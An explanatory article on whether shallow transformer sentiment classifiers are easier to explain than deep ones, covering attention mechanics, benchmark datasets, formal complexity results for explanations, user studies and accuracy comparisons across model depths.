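# Explaining Sentiment Predictions in Shallow and Deep Transformer Classifiers

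## How a transformer classifies sentiment

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text, typically a review, expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. The output is typically one of two labels, positive or negative. A common tool is the transformer, a neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Transformer classifiers label more than nine in ten movie-review sentences correctly, but each label results from many millions of multiplications, and the output does not show which words influenced it.

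Researchers try to recover the reasons for a prediction after it is made, by scoring the words of the review or examining the network's internal parts. Transformers vary greatly in size, and it seems natural to expect a network with one layer, or with fewer and smaller parts, to be easier to explain than a large one. Judging whether this is true requires some knowledge of how a transformer turns a review into a label.

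### From words to a label

The classifier first splits a review such as "not a good film" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that current systems use pieces because single letters make for very long sequences, while a vocabulary of whole words has to be very large and still fails on any word missing from it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the transformer of that name, which is the usual starting point for work on sentiment and has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each word in the example is common enough to be its own token, but a rarer word such as "flightless" is split into "flight" and "less". BERT also puts a classification token, [CLS], in front of every text, and the network gathers information about the whole review at that position.

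Each token then becomes an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. The network looks up one learned vector for the token and adds another for its position in the text. (BERT adds a third to mark which of two texts the token belongs to, but this vector is the same for every token when there is only one text.) Phuong and Hutter point out that without the position vectors, the network would treat its input as a bag of words, ignoring their order. It would classify "not a good film, a bad one" and "not a bad film, a good one" the same way.

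At this stage the vector for "good" contains nothing about the "not" two places earlier. Attention brings that in. Three learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a raw score for how much the second position should count when the network updates the first. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

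$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. For each row, softmax takes the exponential of each entry and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ gives, for each position, a weighted average of the value vectors. The formula divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large inputs push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the model's weights.

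As an example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier has one attention head (a unit that performs the operation above), each value is one number rather than a vector, and only the query at [CLS] matters.

| Position | Scaled score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 1.1 | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
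| film | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials of the scores are roughly 1, 3, 1, 4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the weights. The last column sums to −0.4. If the classifier uses that sum as its score and labels scores above zero as positive, the label is negative, and the logistic function gives the positive label a probability of about 40%.

A real layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own query, key and value matrices, and combines their outputs with a further matrix. Vaswani and colleagues divide the width of the network among the heads, so with a width of 512 and 8 heads, each head has 64 dimensions. They use several heads because a single head can produce only one average per position, which blurs together whatever it draws on.

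A feed-forward network follows attention. In BERT, it widens each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result back to 768. It processes each position separately, so "not" can affect the vector at "good" only through attention. For both attention and the feed-forward network, the model adds the input back to the output (a residual connection) and then rescales the sum (layer normalization). Because of the residual connections, each layer modifies a position's vector instead of replacing it.

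The standard BERT stacks twelve such layers. For classification, it uses only the final vector at [CLS], which it multiplies by a small matrix with one row per label. This gives a score for each label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, the only ones Devlin and colleagues add for the task. Since only the difference between the two scores matters, a single score with zero as the threshold is equivalent.

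All the other weights come from pre-training, in which the network learns to fill in missing words. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, hid most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage actually followed another. They caution that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on labelled reviews then adjusts every weight, both pre-trained and new. A sentiment classifier of this kind therefore contains many mechanisms that were learned for other purposes, and anyone who examines its internals will find them.

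### What "small" can refer to

Depth is the number of layers. It is easily confused with total size because the two increase together when the width is fixed. One layer of the standard BERT has about 7 million parameters, roughly 2.4 million in attention and 4.7 million in the feed-forward network. Twelve layers have 85 million, and the table of token embeddings adds another 23 million regardless of depth. But networks with different widths can have similar sizes and different depths. Devlin and colleagues note that the largest network in *Attention Is All You Need* had an encoder (the part that corresponds to BERT) with only six layers but about 100 million parameters, close to BERT's 110 million, because its vectors were 1,024 numbers wide.

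Under the usual rule, the number of attention heads times the dimensions per head equals the network's width, so at a fixed width, fewer heads means larger heads. Devlin and colleagues trained two six-layer versions of BERT at width 768, one with 12 heads per layer and one with 3. Each head has 64 dimensions in the first and 256 in the second, but the attention matrices are the same size in both. Reducing the number of heads this way leaves fewer units to inspect, but each is more complex, and it saves no parameters. A model with heads that are both few and small must have a narrower network or depart from the rule.

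A shallow network can also be large in other respects. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a sentiment classifier with a single layer and any number of heads. The model is simple enough that the paper gives an explicit formula for its output. Engineers who work on small devices usually measure size by memory instead. *EmbBERT* (2025), for example, is about fitting an attention-based model into less than two megabytes. Below, "shallow" and "deep" refer only to the number of layers.

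### The usual datasets and models

Three collections of reviews are used repeatedly. SST-2 consists of movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. To build the treebank, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, split 11,855 sentences along grammatical lines into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. One of their examples complains that a film doesn't care about "cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". The treebank was meant to capture such cases, where a sentence is negative even though nearly every content word in it is favourable.

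SST-2 reduces the ratings to two classes. Much of its popularity comes from *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine English language tasks that includes it. The training set has about 67,000 examples, far more than the number of sentences, because phrases also count as examples. GLUE's test labels are private, so published results, including those of *EmbBERT*, are often measured on the validation set.

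The IMDb dataset, officially Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, contains whole reviews. It has 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, so lukewarm opinions are rare. According to its documentation in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, no film contributes more than 30 reviews, because reviews of the same film tend to agree.

Yelp reviews cover restaurants, bars, doctors and other local businesses. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun turned them into a two-class dataset for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), labeling reviews with low star ratings negative and those with high ratings positive. It is by far the largest of the three datasets, with 280,000 training reviews per class according to *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification ?* (2017).

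The texts differ most in length. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) sampled all three datasets and found median lengths of 19 words for SST-2, 52 for Yelp and 132 for IMDb, after excluding texts over 512 tokens. An explanation that scores every word is therefore about seven times as long for a typical IMDb review as for a typical SST-2 sentence. Length probably also changes the task. Socher and colleagues observe that a classifier that ignores word order can do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome", whereas the sentiment of a single sentence often depends on a negation.

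The models that recur are four, all with vectors 768 numbers wide and 12 heads per layer.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Context available to each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 110 million | the whole text |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 million | the whole text |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | about 125 million | the whole text |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 124 million | itself and earlier tokens |

DistilBERT is the obvious shallow counterpart to BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, built it by copying every second layer of BERT and training the smaller network to reproduce BERT's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. It has half as many layers as BERT but only 40% fewer parameters, because it keeps the embedding table. Comparisons between the two must account for DistilBERT's training, since a six-layer network that learned from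 text alone, rather than by imitating a deeper network, might work differently inside.

RoBERTa has the same number of layers as BERT, so depth cannot be the cause when explanations of their predictions differ. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer, on ten times as much text, and without the passage-matching objective. They also enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 tokens, which accounts for RoBERTa's extra 15 million parameters.

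GPT-2 is a text generator, and its attention runs only from left to right. In "not a good film", the vector at "good" can include information from "not", but not the reverse. Only the last position has access to the whole review, so a classifier built on GPT-2 normally predicts the label from the vector there and needs no [CLS]. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that the smallest version has 117 million parameters, while the model's page at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, lists 124 million. Adding up the parameters in the layers and embedding tables supports the second figure.

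### What an attribution looks like

An attribution is a list of scores, one per word, that measure how much each word contributed to a particular prediction. For the invented classifier above, the last column of the table can serve as an attribution, with scores of −1.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and zero for the other words. The sign shows whether a word pushed the prediction toward positive or negative sentiment, and the size shows how strongly. Papers often print the review with the words shaded green for positive scores and red for negative ones. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers have to choose how to combine the tokens' scores.

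Larger networks have no such column to copy out, so researchers have devised many ways to produce one. Some methods use the attention weights directly. Others compute gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as a word's embedding changes, or delete and mask words and record how the output changes. These methods can disagree. Lopardo and colleagues ran seven variants on a single prediction by a sentiment model. All seven gave a lot of weight to the word "questionable", but only two marked it as pushing towards the negative label. Only the two based on attention ranked "popular" highest. Attention weights are never negative, so they could not have shown which way "questionable" pushed. Readers cannot tell from a list of scores alone whether it is faithful to the computation or merely plausible.

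Even a faithful attribution does not describe the network's internal steps. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish methods that explain a trained model's individual predictions from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the procedure the model has learned. In a mechanistic study, researchers might switch off each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads in turn and measure what changes.

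In the invented classifier, "not" has a fixed value of −4 and lowers the score whatever words surround it. A deeper network could instead carry information about "not" to the position of "good" in an early layer, reverse what that position holds, and pass the result on to [CLS]. Both might yield the same scores for the four words in the review, but they could classify other reviews differently. If "good" is replaced with "bad", which has a value of −2 and the same attention weight, the invented classifier's score drops from −0.4 to −2.0, while the deeper network could correctly label "not a bad film" as positive.

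## What "easier to explain" can mean

People who call a model easy to explain may mean that they can follow its whole calculation, that its parts have clear meanings, that a computer can find the reasons for a prediction quickly, or that users can guess what the model will do next. A shallow classifier could do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### Following the calculation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) splits transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of a prediction from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, which adds up one weight per feature, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data.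 Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton disputes many researchers' view that linear models are inherently interpretable. A big enough linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a linear sentiment classifier with a weight for each of 30,000 vocabulary entries is too large to take in at once. A single prediction for a short review is easier to follow, because it involves only a few of those weights. Lipton makes a similar point about decision trees, where the path to one answer may be far shorter than the tree.

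Decomposability also depends on the features. A weight on the word "good" is readable, but a weight on the 417th number of an embedding is not. Even readable weights can mislead, because they depend on which other features the model has. Lipton's example is the association between vaccination and flu risk, which can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age or a weak immune system. Similarly, the weight on "good" will probably change if the model gains a separate feature for "not good".

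No transformer of realistic size is simulatable. One layer of BERT needs about 7 million multiplications per token. Someone doing one multiplication a second nonstop would take over four years to run one layer on a 20-token sentence, and over fifty years to run twelve. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition restrict it to a range of a few orders of magnitude. Algorithmic transparency does not favour the shallow network either. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the corresponding parts of the output matrix, gives different weights but identical predictions, so even a one-layer transformer has no unique solution. Decomposability is more promising, because in the first layer each key and value still belongs to one word.

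### Faithful and plausible explanations

Attributions, which Lipton classes as post-hoc interpretations, can be convincing but wrong. Suppose a classifier labels "not a good film" negative only because "film" happened to appear more often in the negative training reviews. An explanation that highlights "not" and "good" would be plausible but unfaithful, while most readers would think the faithful explanation, which highlights "film", was a mistake.

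Researchers often evaluate explanations by comparing them with the words that human experts marked as important. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, point out that this measures only plausibility. It is therefore a poor way to compare explanations of shallow and deep classifiers. If a twelve-layer classifier handles negation more like people do than a one-layer classifier does, its explanations will match the human markings better, even if they describe the classifier's computation no more accurately.

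### Three questions about one prediction

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability by how much computation an explanation requires, rather than by human judgement. Under this definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question if answering the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. The models take yes-or-no features, such as whether each word is present, and return one of two labels.

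The invented classifier that reads "not a good film" fits this description if every word keeps its score and value and the only permitted change is to delete words. Deleting a word raises the attention weights of the others, but it multiplies them all by the same positive number. The sign of the output therefore depends only on a plain sum over the words present, in which each word contributes its exponential times its value. That is 3 × −4 = −12 for "not", 4 × 2 = 8 for "good" and zero for the rest. With all four words the sum is −4, so the label is negative. (A second head with different weights can break this equivalence, because each head rescales by its own factor.)

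Barceló and colleagues study three questions. The first, minimum change required, is how few features one must flip to change the label. Here the answer is one, because deleting "not" raises the sum to 8. The second is how small a sufficient reason can be, where a sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the label whatever the other features are. "Not" suffices by itself, because the sum is negative whenever it is present. The third, counting completions, is how many settings of the remaining features lead to a positive label when some features are fixed. If "good" has to stay, the other three words can be kept or deleted in eight ways, and the four without "not" are positive.

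These answers are easy to find for four words. Barceló and colleagues prove how hard the questions are in general for three kinds of model. A perceptron is a linear model with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, but its branches may rejoin, and no path tests the same feature twice. A multilayer perceptron stacks layers of weighted sums and sets negative results to zero between layers, much like the feed-forward networks inside a transformer.

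| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a given sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

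For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time. The same is true of counterexamples for a coNP-complete problem. Problems that are complete for $\Sigma_2^p$ would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the valid answers to an NP problem.

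The first three questions are easy to answer for a perceptron because its features can be ranked by how strongly each supports the current label. Flipping the top few is the best way to change the label, and fixing the top few is the best way to guarantee it. No such ranking exists for a multilayer perceptron, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. Counting is hard even for the perceptron because it amounts to counting the sets of items that fit in a knapsack, although a good approximation is easy to compute. Perceptrons are easier to interpret than decision diagrams in one comparison and harder in another, so even these simple models have no single order of interpretability.

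### Where depth enters the theory

The table does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones because, as Barceló and colleagues note, all their hardness results for multilayer perceptrons already hold with a small, fixed number of layers. To find a difference, they use parameterized complexity, which treats part of the input as a small number $k$. In the minimum-change problem, $k$ is the number of features one may flip. Trying every set of $k$ words in a review of $n$ words takes roughly $n^k$ runs of the classifier, and the question is whether a faster method could keep $k$ out of the exponent of $n$.

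Problems for which this seems impossible form a hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues use a version called W(Maj), which is based on circuits of majority gates, gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Level $t$ corresponds roughly to circuits of depth $t$. Their theorem applies to multilayer perceptrons in which the number of digits in each weight is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons. For every $t\ge 1$, the minimum-change problem for such networks with $3t+3$ layers is hard for level $t$ and lies within level $3t+7$.

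Setting $t=1$ puts the problem for six-layer networks within level 10, and setting $t=11$ makes the problem for 36-layer networks hard for level 11. If the levels are distinct, as is usually assumed but not proved, six-layer networks are strictly more interpretable than 36-layer networks with respect to this question. In general, the theorem separates networks with $3t+3$ layers from networks with $9t+27$ layers.

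This result supports the intuition that shallow models are easier to explain, but it does not cover the models people compare in practice. The feed-forward network in each transformer layer has two layers of the kind the theorem counts. Counting only these, DistilBERT has 12 and BERT has 24, but a deeper network would need 54 for the theorem to separate it from one with 12. The theorem also leaves out attention and addresses only one of the three questions.

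The theorem is about worst cases. Such proofs rely on networks constructed to encode a difficult problem, and a network trained on film reviews may be much easier to explain. The length of the text can also matter more than depth. For a 19-word sentence, the median in SST-2, a computer can try all 524,288 combinations of deletions on a classifier of any depth. The median IMDb review has 132 words and about 5 × 10³⁹ combinations, which rules out a full search even with one layer. Trying every pair of words, however, takes only 8,646 runs. Barceló and colleagues themselves call for an analysis less focused on worst cases. They also say that their notion of interpretability is not definitive, since most definitions refer to human understanding.

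Later results on other explanations suggest that width matters more than depth. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study SHAP, which scores a feature by how much adding it changes the output, in a weighted average over all sets of the other features. They consider networks whose weights and intermediate values are all +1 or −1. Computing exact SHAP scores for these networks is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. The running time of their method grows exponentially with width but only polynomially with depth, so it is polynomial at any fixed width. This does not contradict Barceló and colleagues, who ask a different question about a different kind of network. But a claim that smaller models are easier to explain has to specify whether "smaller" means narrower or shallower. Removing eleven of twelve layers while keeping vectors of 768 numbers would reduce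 the wrong dimension for computing exact SHAP scores.

Relaxing the definition of a sufficient reason does not remove the difficulty either. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes robust reasons, which hold for every value of the other features within some range, from probabilistic reasons, which hold with high probability, and baseline reasons, which hold when a fixed value replaces the other features. For text, the [MASK] token from BERT's pre-training is a natural baseline. The baseline definition is much easier to satisfy. If [MASK] has a value of zero in the invented classifier, replacing all four words with it gives a score of zero, which counts as negative, so the empty set is already a baseline reason for the negative label.

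Yet finding the smallest baseline reason is NP-complete for standard neural networks, and so is finding any approximation guaranteed to be much better than returning the whole input. Simple models can also be hard to explain. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that, for decision trees, finding a probabilistic reason from which no feature can be dropped is NP-hard.

### Results for networks with attention

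Complexity results for transformers mostly concern the more basic problem of whether a given classifier accepts any text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) uses a spam filter to explain how this problem relates to sufficient reasons. To prove that a set of suspicious words always leads to rejection, one must show that the filter accepts no message containing all of them.

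Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve this problem for every transformer encoder in a certain class. In this class, each head attends only to its highest-scoring positions, texts may have any length, and the embeddings can represent positions precisely enough. Four layers are enough for the proof. If the length of the text is limited, the problem becomes NP-complete, provided that the algorithm's running time may grow with the limit itself. They leave open whether their hardness results also hold for softmax attention, which BERT uses.

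*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) also studies attention that picks a single position, and its results hold when numbers have a fixed precision, as on real hardware. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that it takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. It is equally hard to decide whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts, as one would to prove that a distilled classifier always agrees with its teacher. Bergsträßer and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and others that verification is undecidable for softmax attention too, if the network has no position encodings and its precision is unbounded.

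These results don't show whether a six-layer transformer is easier to explain than a twelve-layer one. Both have more than the four layers that the proof by Sälzer and colleagues requires, and the proof does not cover networks with one to three layers. There is therefore little formal argument that shallow transformers are easier to explain, and the better evidence has to come from measurements on trained models.

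### Whether people predict simpler models better

Psychological experiments test simulatability in a looser sense than Lipton's, by asking people to guess a model's output instead of computing it. In the first experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices, most with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. For the apartments used in the main comparison, the predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference had to come from the presentation.

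People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even people who saw no weights. Seeing the weights also made one kind of error harder to catch. The model's prediction was far too high for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights stayed closer to that prediction than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and in a later experiment the difference nearly disappeared when a message pointed out the odd configuration.

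Eight numbers were already too many, which makes it less likely that people will understand a classifier by looking at the weights of its one layer. The length of an explanation also matters. In the user studies of *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), sparse explanations helped people most when they had to predict outputs under time pressure, but faithful explanations worked equally well when there was no time pressure.

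The results are weaker on text. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two kinds of simulation. In forward simulation, people predict a model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and an explanation, then predict the output after the input is edited. None of the methods they tested clearly improved people's predictions in both kinds of simulation on their text task.

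Arora and colleagues come closest to comparing a simple and a deep text classifier. They trained a linear word-count model and a BERT model to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and the models reached accuracies of 87.8% and 89.8%, respectively. Participants guessed a model's label, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence. They saw highlighted words while editing in the training rounds but not in the test rounds.

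Participants guessed both models' predictions barely better than chance. Without explanations, they were right 53.1% of the time for the linear model and 57.1% for BERT. Showing them the linear model's weights raised their accuracy on it only to 54.5%, and no explanation of BERT made a statistically significant difference. The study had about 25 people per group and was not designed to rank the two models, but its results don't suggest that the linear model was easier to predict.

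Editing gave clearer results. People who had trained with the linear model's weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points in the test rounds, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. For BERT, two standard attribution methods (LIME and integrated gradients) did not help in the test rounds. A linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. After seeing its weights and its 20 strongest words for each label, people lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 without explanations. The imitation disagreed with BERT on roughly one review in eight. A simple explanation of a deep classifier can apparently be useful even when it is not fully faithful.

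A sentiment study would also need to keep participants from doing well by relying on their own opinion of the review. Someone who ignores the explanation and just reads the review will usually agree with a classifier that is right nine times out of ten. Arora and colleagues chose fake reviews partly because people are bad at spotting them. Replacing the human participants with a language model does not solve the problem, since *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that such simulators can bypass the explanations. Edited reviews and reviews that the classifier gets wrong are more informative tests.

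### Questions for comparing depths

These standards lead to questions that one can put to a shallow and a deep classifier on the same reviews, preferably with similar training and accuracy:

- Can one write the score as an explicit function of the words in the review, and how many terms does the function have?
- How many words must one delete to flip the label, and how many runs of the classifier does it take to find them?
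- How few words are enough to keep the label when [MASK] replaces all the others?
- When someone removes the words that an attribution ranks highest or lowest, does the prediction change as the scores imply? (Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure this.)
- How much better do people predict the labels of edited reviews after seeing explanations than after seeing none?

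## What fewer layers cost in accuracy

A shallow classifier can be as accurate as a deep one, but this depends largely on how the two are trained. A one-layer transformer can match a six-layer one when both are trained only on labelled reviews. Extra layers usually improve accuracy if the models are first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, and the first few extra layers help most.

### One wide layer instead of six

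Brown, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Attention Is the Way Forward for Transformers?*, varied the depth of transformer classifiers while keeping the total number of attention heads the same. Their deepest sentiment model had six layers of 8 heads, and the others had three layers of 16, two of 24 and one of 48. They trained every model three times, without pre-training, and ran the experiment with standard attention and nine variants, most of them meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Two of the four tasks used IMDb reviews, one as tokens and the other as bytes (roughly, single characters). The other two were ListOps, where the model works out the result of nested operations, and judging whether two research papers are related.

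The table gives test accuracy on the IMDb reviews, in per cent. The last row shows an extra model that Brown and colleagues trained with standard attention only.

| Layers × heads per layer | Standard attention, tokens | Standard attention, bytes | Mean of ten types, tokens | Mean of ten types, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 | 85.8 | 62.6 | 84.8 | 61.2 |
| 3 × 16 | 85.8 | 63.4 | 84.7 | 61.2 |
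| 2 × 24 | 85.9 | 63.3 | 84.6 | 61.3 |
| 1 × 48 | 85.5 | 62.4 | 84.7 | 60.8 |
| 1 × 8 | 84.0 | 59.6 | – | – |

The drop from 85.8% to 85.5% could easily be chance, since the six-layer model's results had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across runs. Reducing the number of heads to 8 lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. The shallow classifier that performs about as well as the deep one therefore has just as many heads to examine, a caveat to Brown and colleagues' claim that it is more interpretable.

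Averaged over all tasks and attention types, the one-layer models scored 0.3 points higher than the deepest ones. That gain comes from ListOps, where some runs got stuck at 17–20% accuracy and wide models were more likely to get past that range. On the two sentiment tasks, the one-layer models scored 0.1 and 0.4 points lower.

The wide models are also smaller. Leaving out embeddings, the number of weights is

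$$2LE(2AH+M)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $E$ the width of the embeddings (512 for the sentiment models), $A$ the dimensions per head (64), $H$ the heads per layer and $M$ the inner width of the feed-forward network (2,048). This gives 18.9 million weights for six layers of 8 heads, 8.4 million for one layer of 48 and 3.1 million for one layer of 8. The attention weights depend only on the total number of heads, so the wide model's whole saving comes from having one feed-forward network instead of six. It also departs from the usual rule for the size of heads: its 48 heads have 3,072 dimensions between them, six times the width of the embeddings.

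With fewer layers, the standard byte-level model shrank from 230 to 110 mebibytes in memory. The token-level model shrank only from 779 to 659 mebibytes, because the embedding table makes up most of its size. Across all tasks and attention types, the widest models were 71% of the size of the deepest.

The shallow models were also faster, because layers have to run one after another while heads in the same layer can run in parallel. On a CPU, the standard model's time for one tokenized review fell from 60 to 34 milliseconds. Brown and colleagues report average speed-ups of 3.1 times on a CPU and 1.9 times on a GPU, but much of the CPU average comes from a few attention variants that were extremely slow when deep.

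Longformer was the main exception on accuracy. Brown and colleagues used a version in which each position attends only to a window of 512 neighbours. Going from six layers to one lowered its accuracy from 86.0% to 84.1% on tokens and from 61.6% to 57.5% on bytes. They attribute the loss to the fact that information needs several layers to travel from window to window. If the window is centred, the [CLS] position at the front of the text reaches about 256 positions in one layer. That is half of a 500-token review but only a quarter of a 1,000-byte one, which would fit the larger loss on bytes. A one-layer classifier for long reviews needs attention that covers the whole text.

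### Why training from scratch limits the result

Brown and colleagues avoided pre-training because repeating it for every combination of depth and attention would have taken too much computation, and weights from existing deep models would have favoured depth. This made the comparison fairer, but the classifiers had to learn English from the labelled reviews alone. An accuracy of 85.8% is low for IMDb, where a linear model on word counts can reach almost 90%, as described below. If six layers cannot beat word counts, they are probably not using the more complicated processing that depth allows, so it is less surprising that one layer does just as well.

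An earlier paper, *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019), supports this reading. It tested 24 small versions of BERT with 2 to 12 layers and vectors 128 to 768 numbers wide. When the models started from random weights, their accuracy on SST-2 closely followed their number of parameters. With pre-training, depth mattered more than width. For example, a six-layer model with a width of 512 clearly beat a two-layer model with a width of 768, even though the two-layer model had more parameters (39.2 million against 35.4 million).

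Pre-training itself seems to go badly in very shallow networks. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained text generators of many depths and widths and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. At a width of 512, the loss was 3.945 with two layers, 3.543 with eight and 3.435 with sixteen. The sixteen-layer model gave the correct token about 1.7 times as much probability, on geometric average, as the two-layer model. With 24 layers the loss rose slightly, to 3.468. Fahim and Karim conclude that many large models are too deep for their width. They trained each model only once, so the rise of 0.033 is weak evidence for that conclusion, but the gap of 0.510 between two and sixteen layers is much larger.

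There is also a theoretical argument against a single layer. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves that for some functions, a one-layer transformer needs a number of parameters that grows very quickly with the accuracy required, because it can compare each token with the rest of the text only once. To get within an error of $\varepsilon$, the number must grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-k}$. With $H$ heads of $n$ dimensions each and a text of $T$ tokens, the part of $k$ that depends on length is

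$$\frac{T-2H}{H(n+1)+1}$$

For 48 heads of 64 dimensions and a 500-token review, this comes to only 0.13. The theorem therefore does not seriously limit a classifier like Brown and colleagues' widest one, and classifying sentiment may not require such functions.

More recently, Badola, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested wide, shallow transformers in *Shallow Transformers with Applications Towards Image and Text Classification*. Their models place layers side by side instead of stacking them and combine them through gates that have no parameters. The paper reports competitive results, but its detailed analysis is on images and it describes its results for a shallow version of BERT as preliminary, so how fewer layers affect accuracy on text remains unsettled.

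### Pre-trained models of different depths

Google's *BERT Miniatures* page gives SST-2 test scores for four of the small models that Turc and colleagues released. The last row of the table is for the six-layer model from their paper.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | SST-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 4.4 million | 83.2 |
| 4 | 256 | 11.3 million | 85.9 |
| 4 | 512 | 29.1 million | 89.7 |
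| 8 | 512 | 41.7 million | 89.6 |
| 6 | 768 | 67.5 million | 92.5 |

Going from four to eight layers at the same width did not change sentiment accuracy, but it raised accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another from 77.6% to 80.0%. Widening the four-layer model added 3.8 points. This is consistent with Turc and colleagues' finding about depth, since the wide model that did badly in their comparison had only two layers. Most of the benefit of depth for classifying single sentences may come within the first four to six layers.

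Six-layer DistilBERT came close to twelve-layer BERT in accuracy. Sanh and colleagues reported 91.3% for DistilBERT and 92.7% for BERT on SST-2, and 92.8% and 93.5% on IMDb. In their speed test, DistilBERT processed the same texts in 410 seconds, compared with 668 for BERT. The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences, so a gap of 1.4 points is about 12 sentences. Later researchers who fine-tuned DistilBERT got between 90.4% and 92.2%, so small differences between depths mean little unless the same people trained all the models in the same way.

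These scores are now out of date. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained a family of classifiers called Ettin, all on the same data with nearly the same settings.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | SST-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 256 | 17 million | 91.2 |
| 10 | 384 | 32 million | 92.0 |
| 19 | 512 | 68 million | 94.4 |
| 22 | 768 | 150 million | 95.8 |
| 28 | 1,024 | 400 million | 96.7 |
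| 28 | 1,792 | 1 billion | 97.1 |

In the same evaluation, BERT scored 93.1%. The seven-layer model makes more than two and a half times as many errors as the 28-layer, 400-million-parameter model, so a shallow classifier now falls further behind the best available model than it did in 2019. However, the deeper models in this family are also wider, so we can't tell from the table how much depth and width each contribute.

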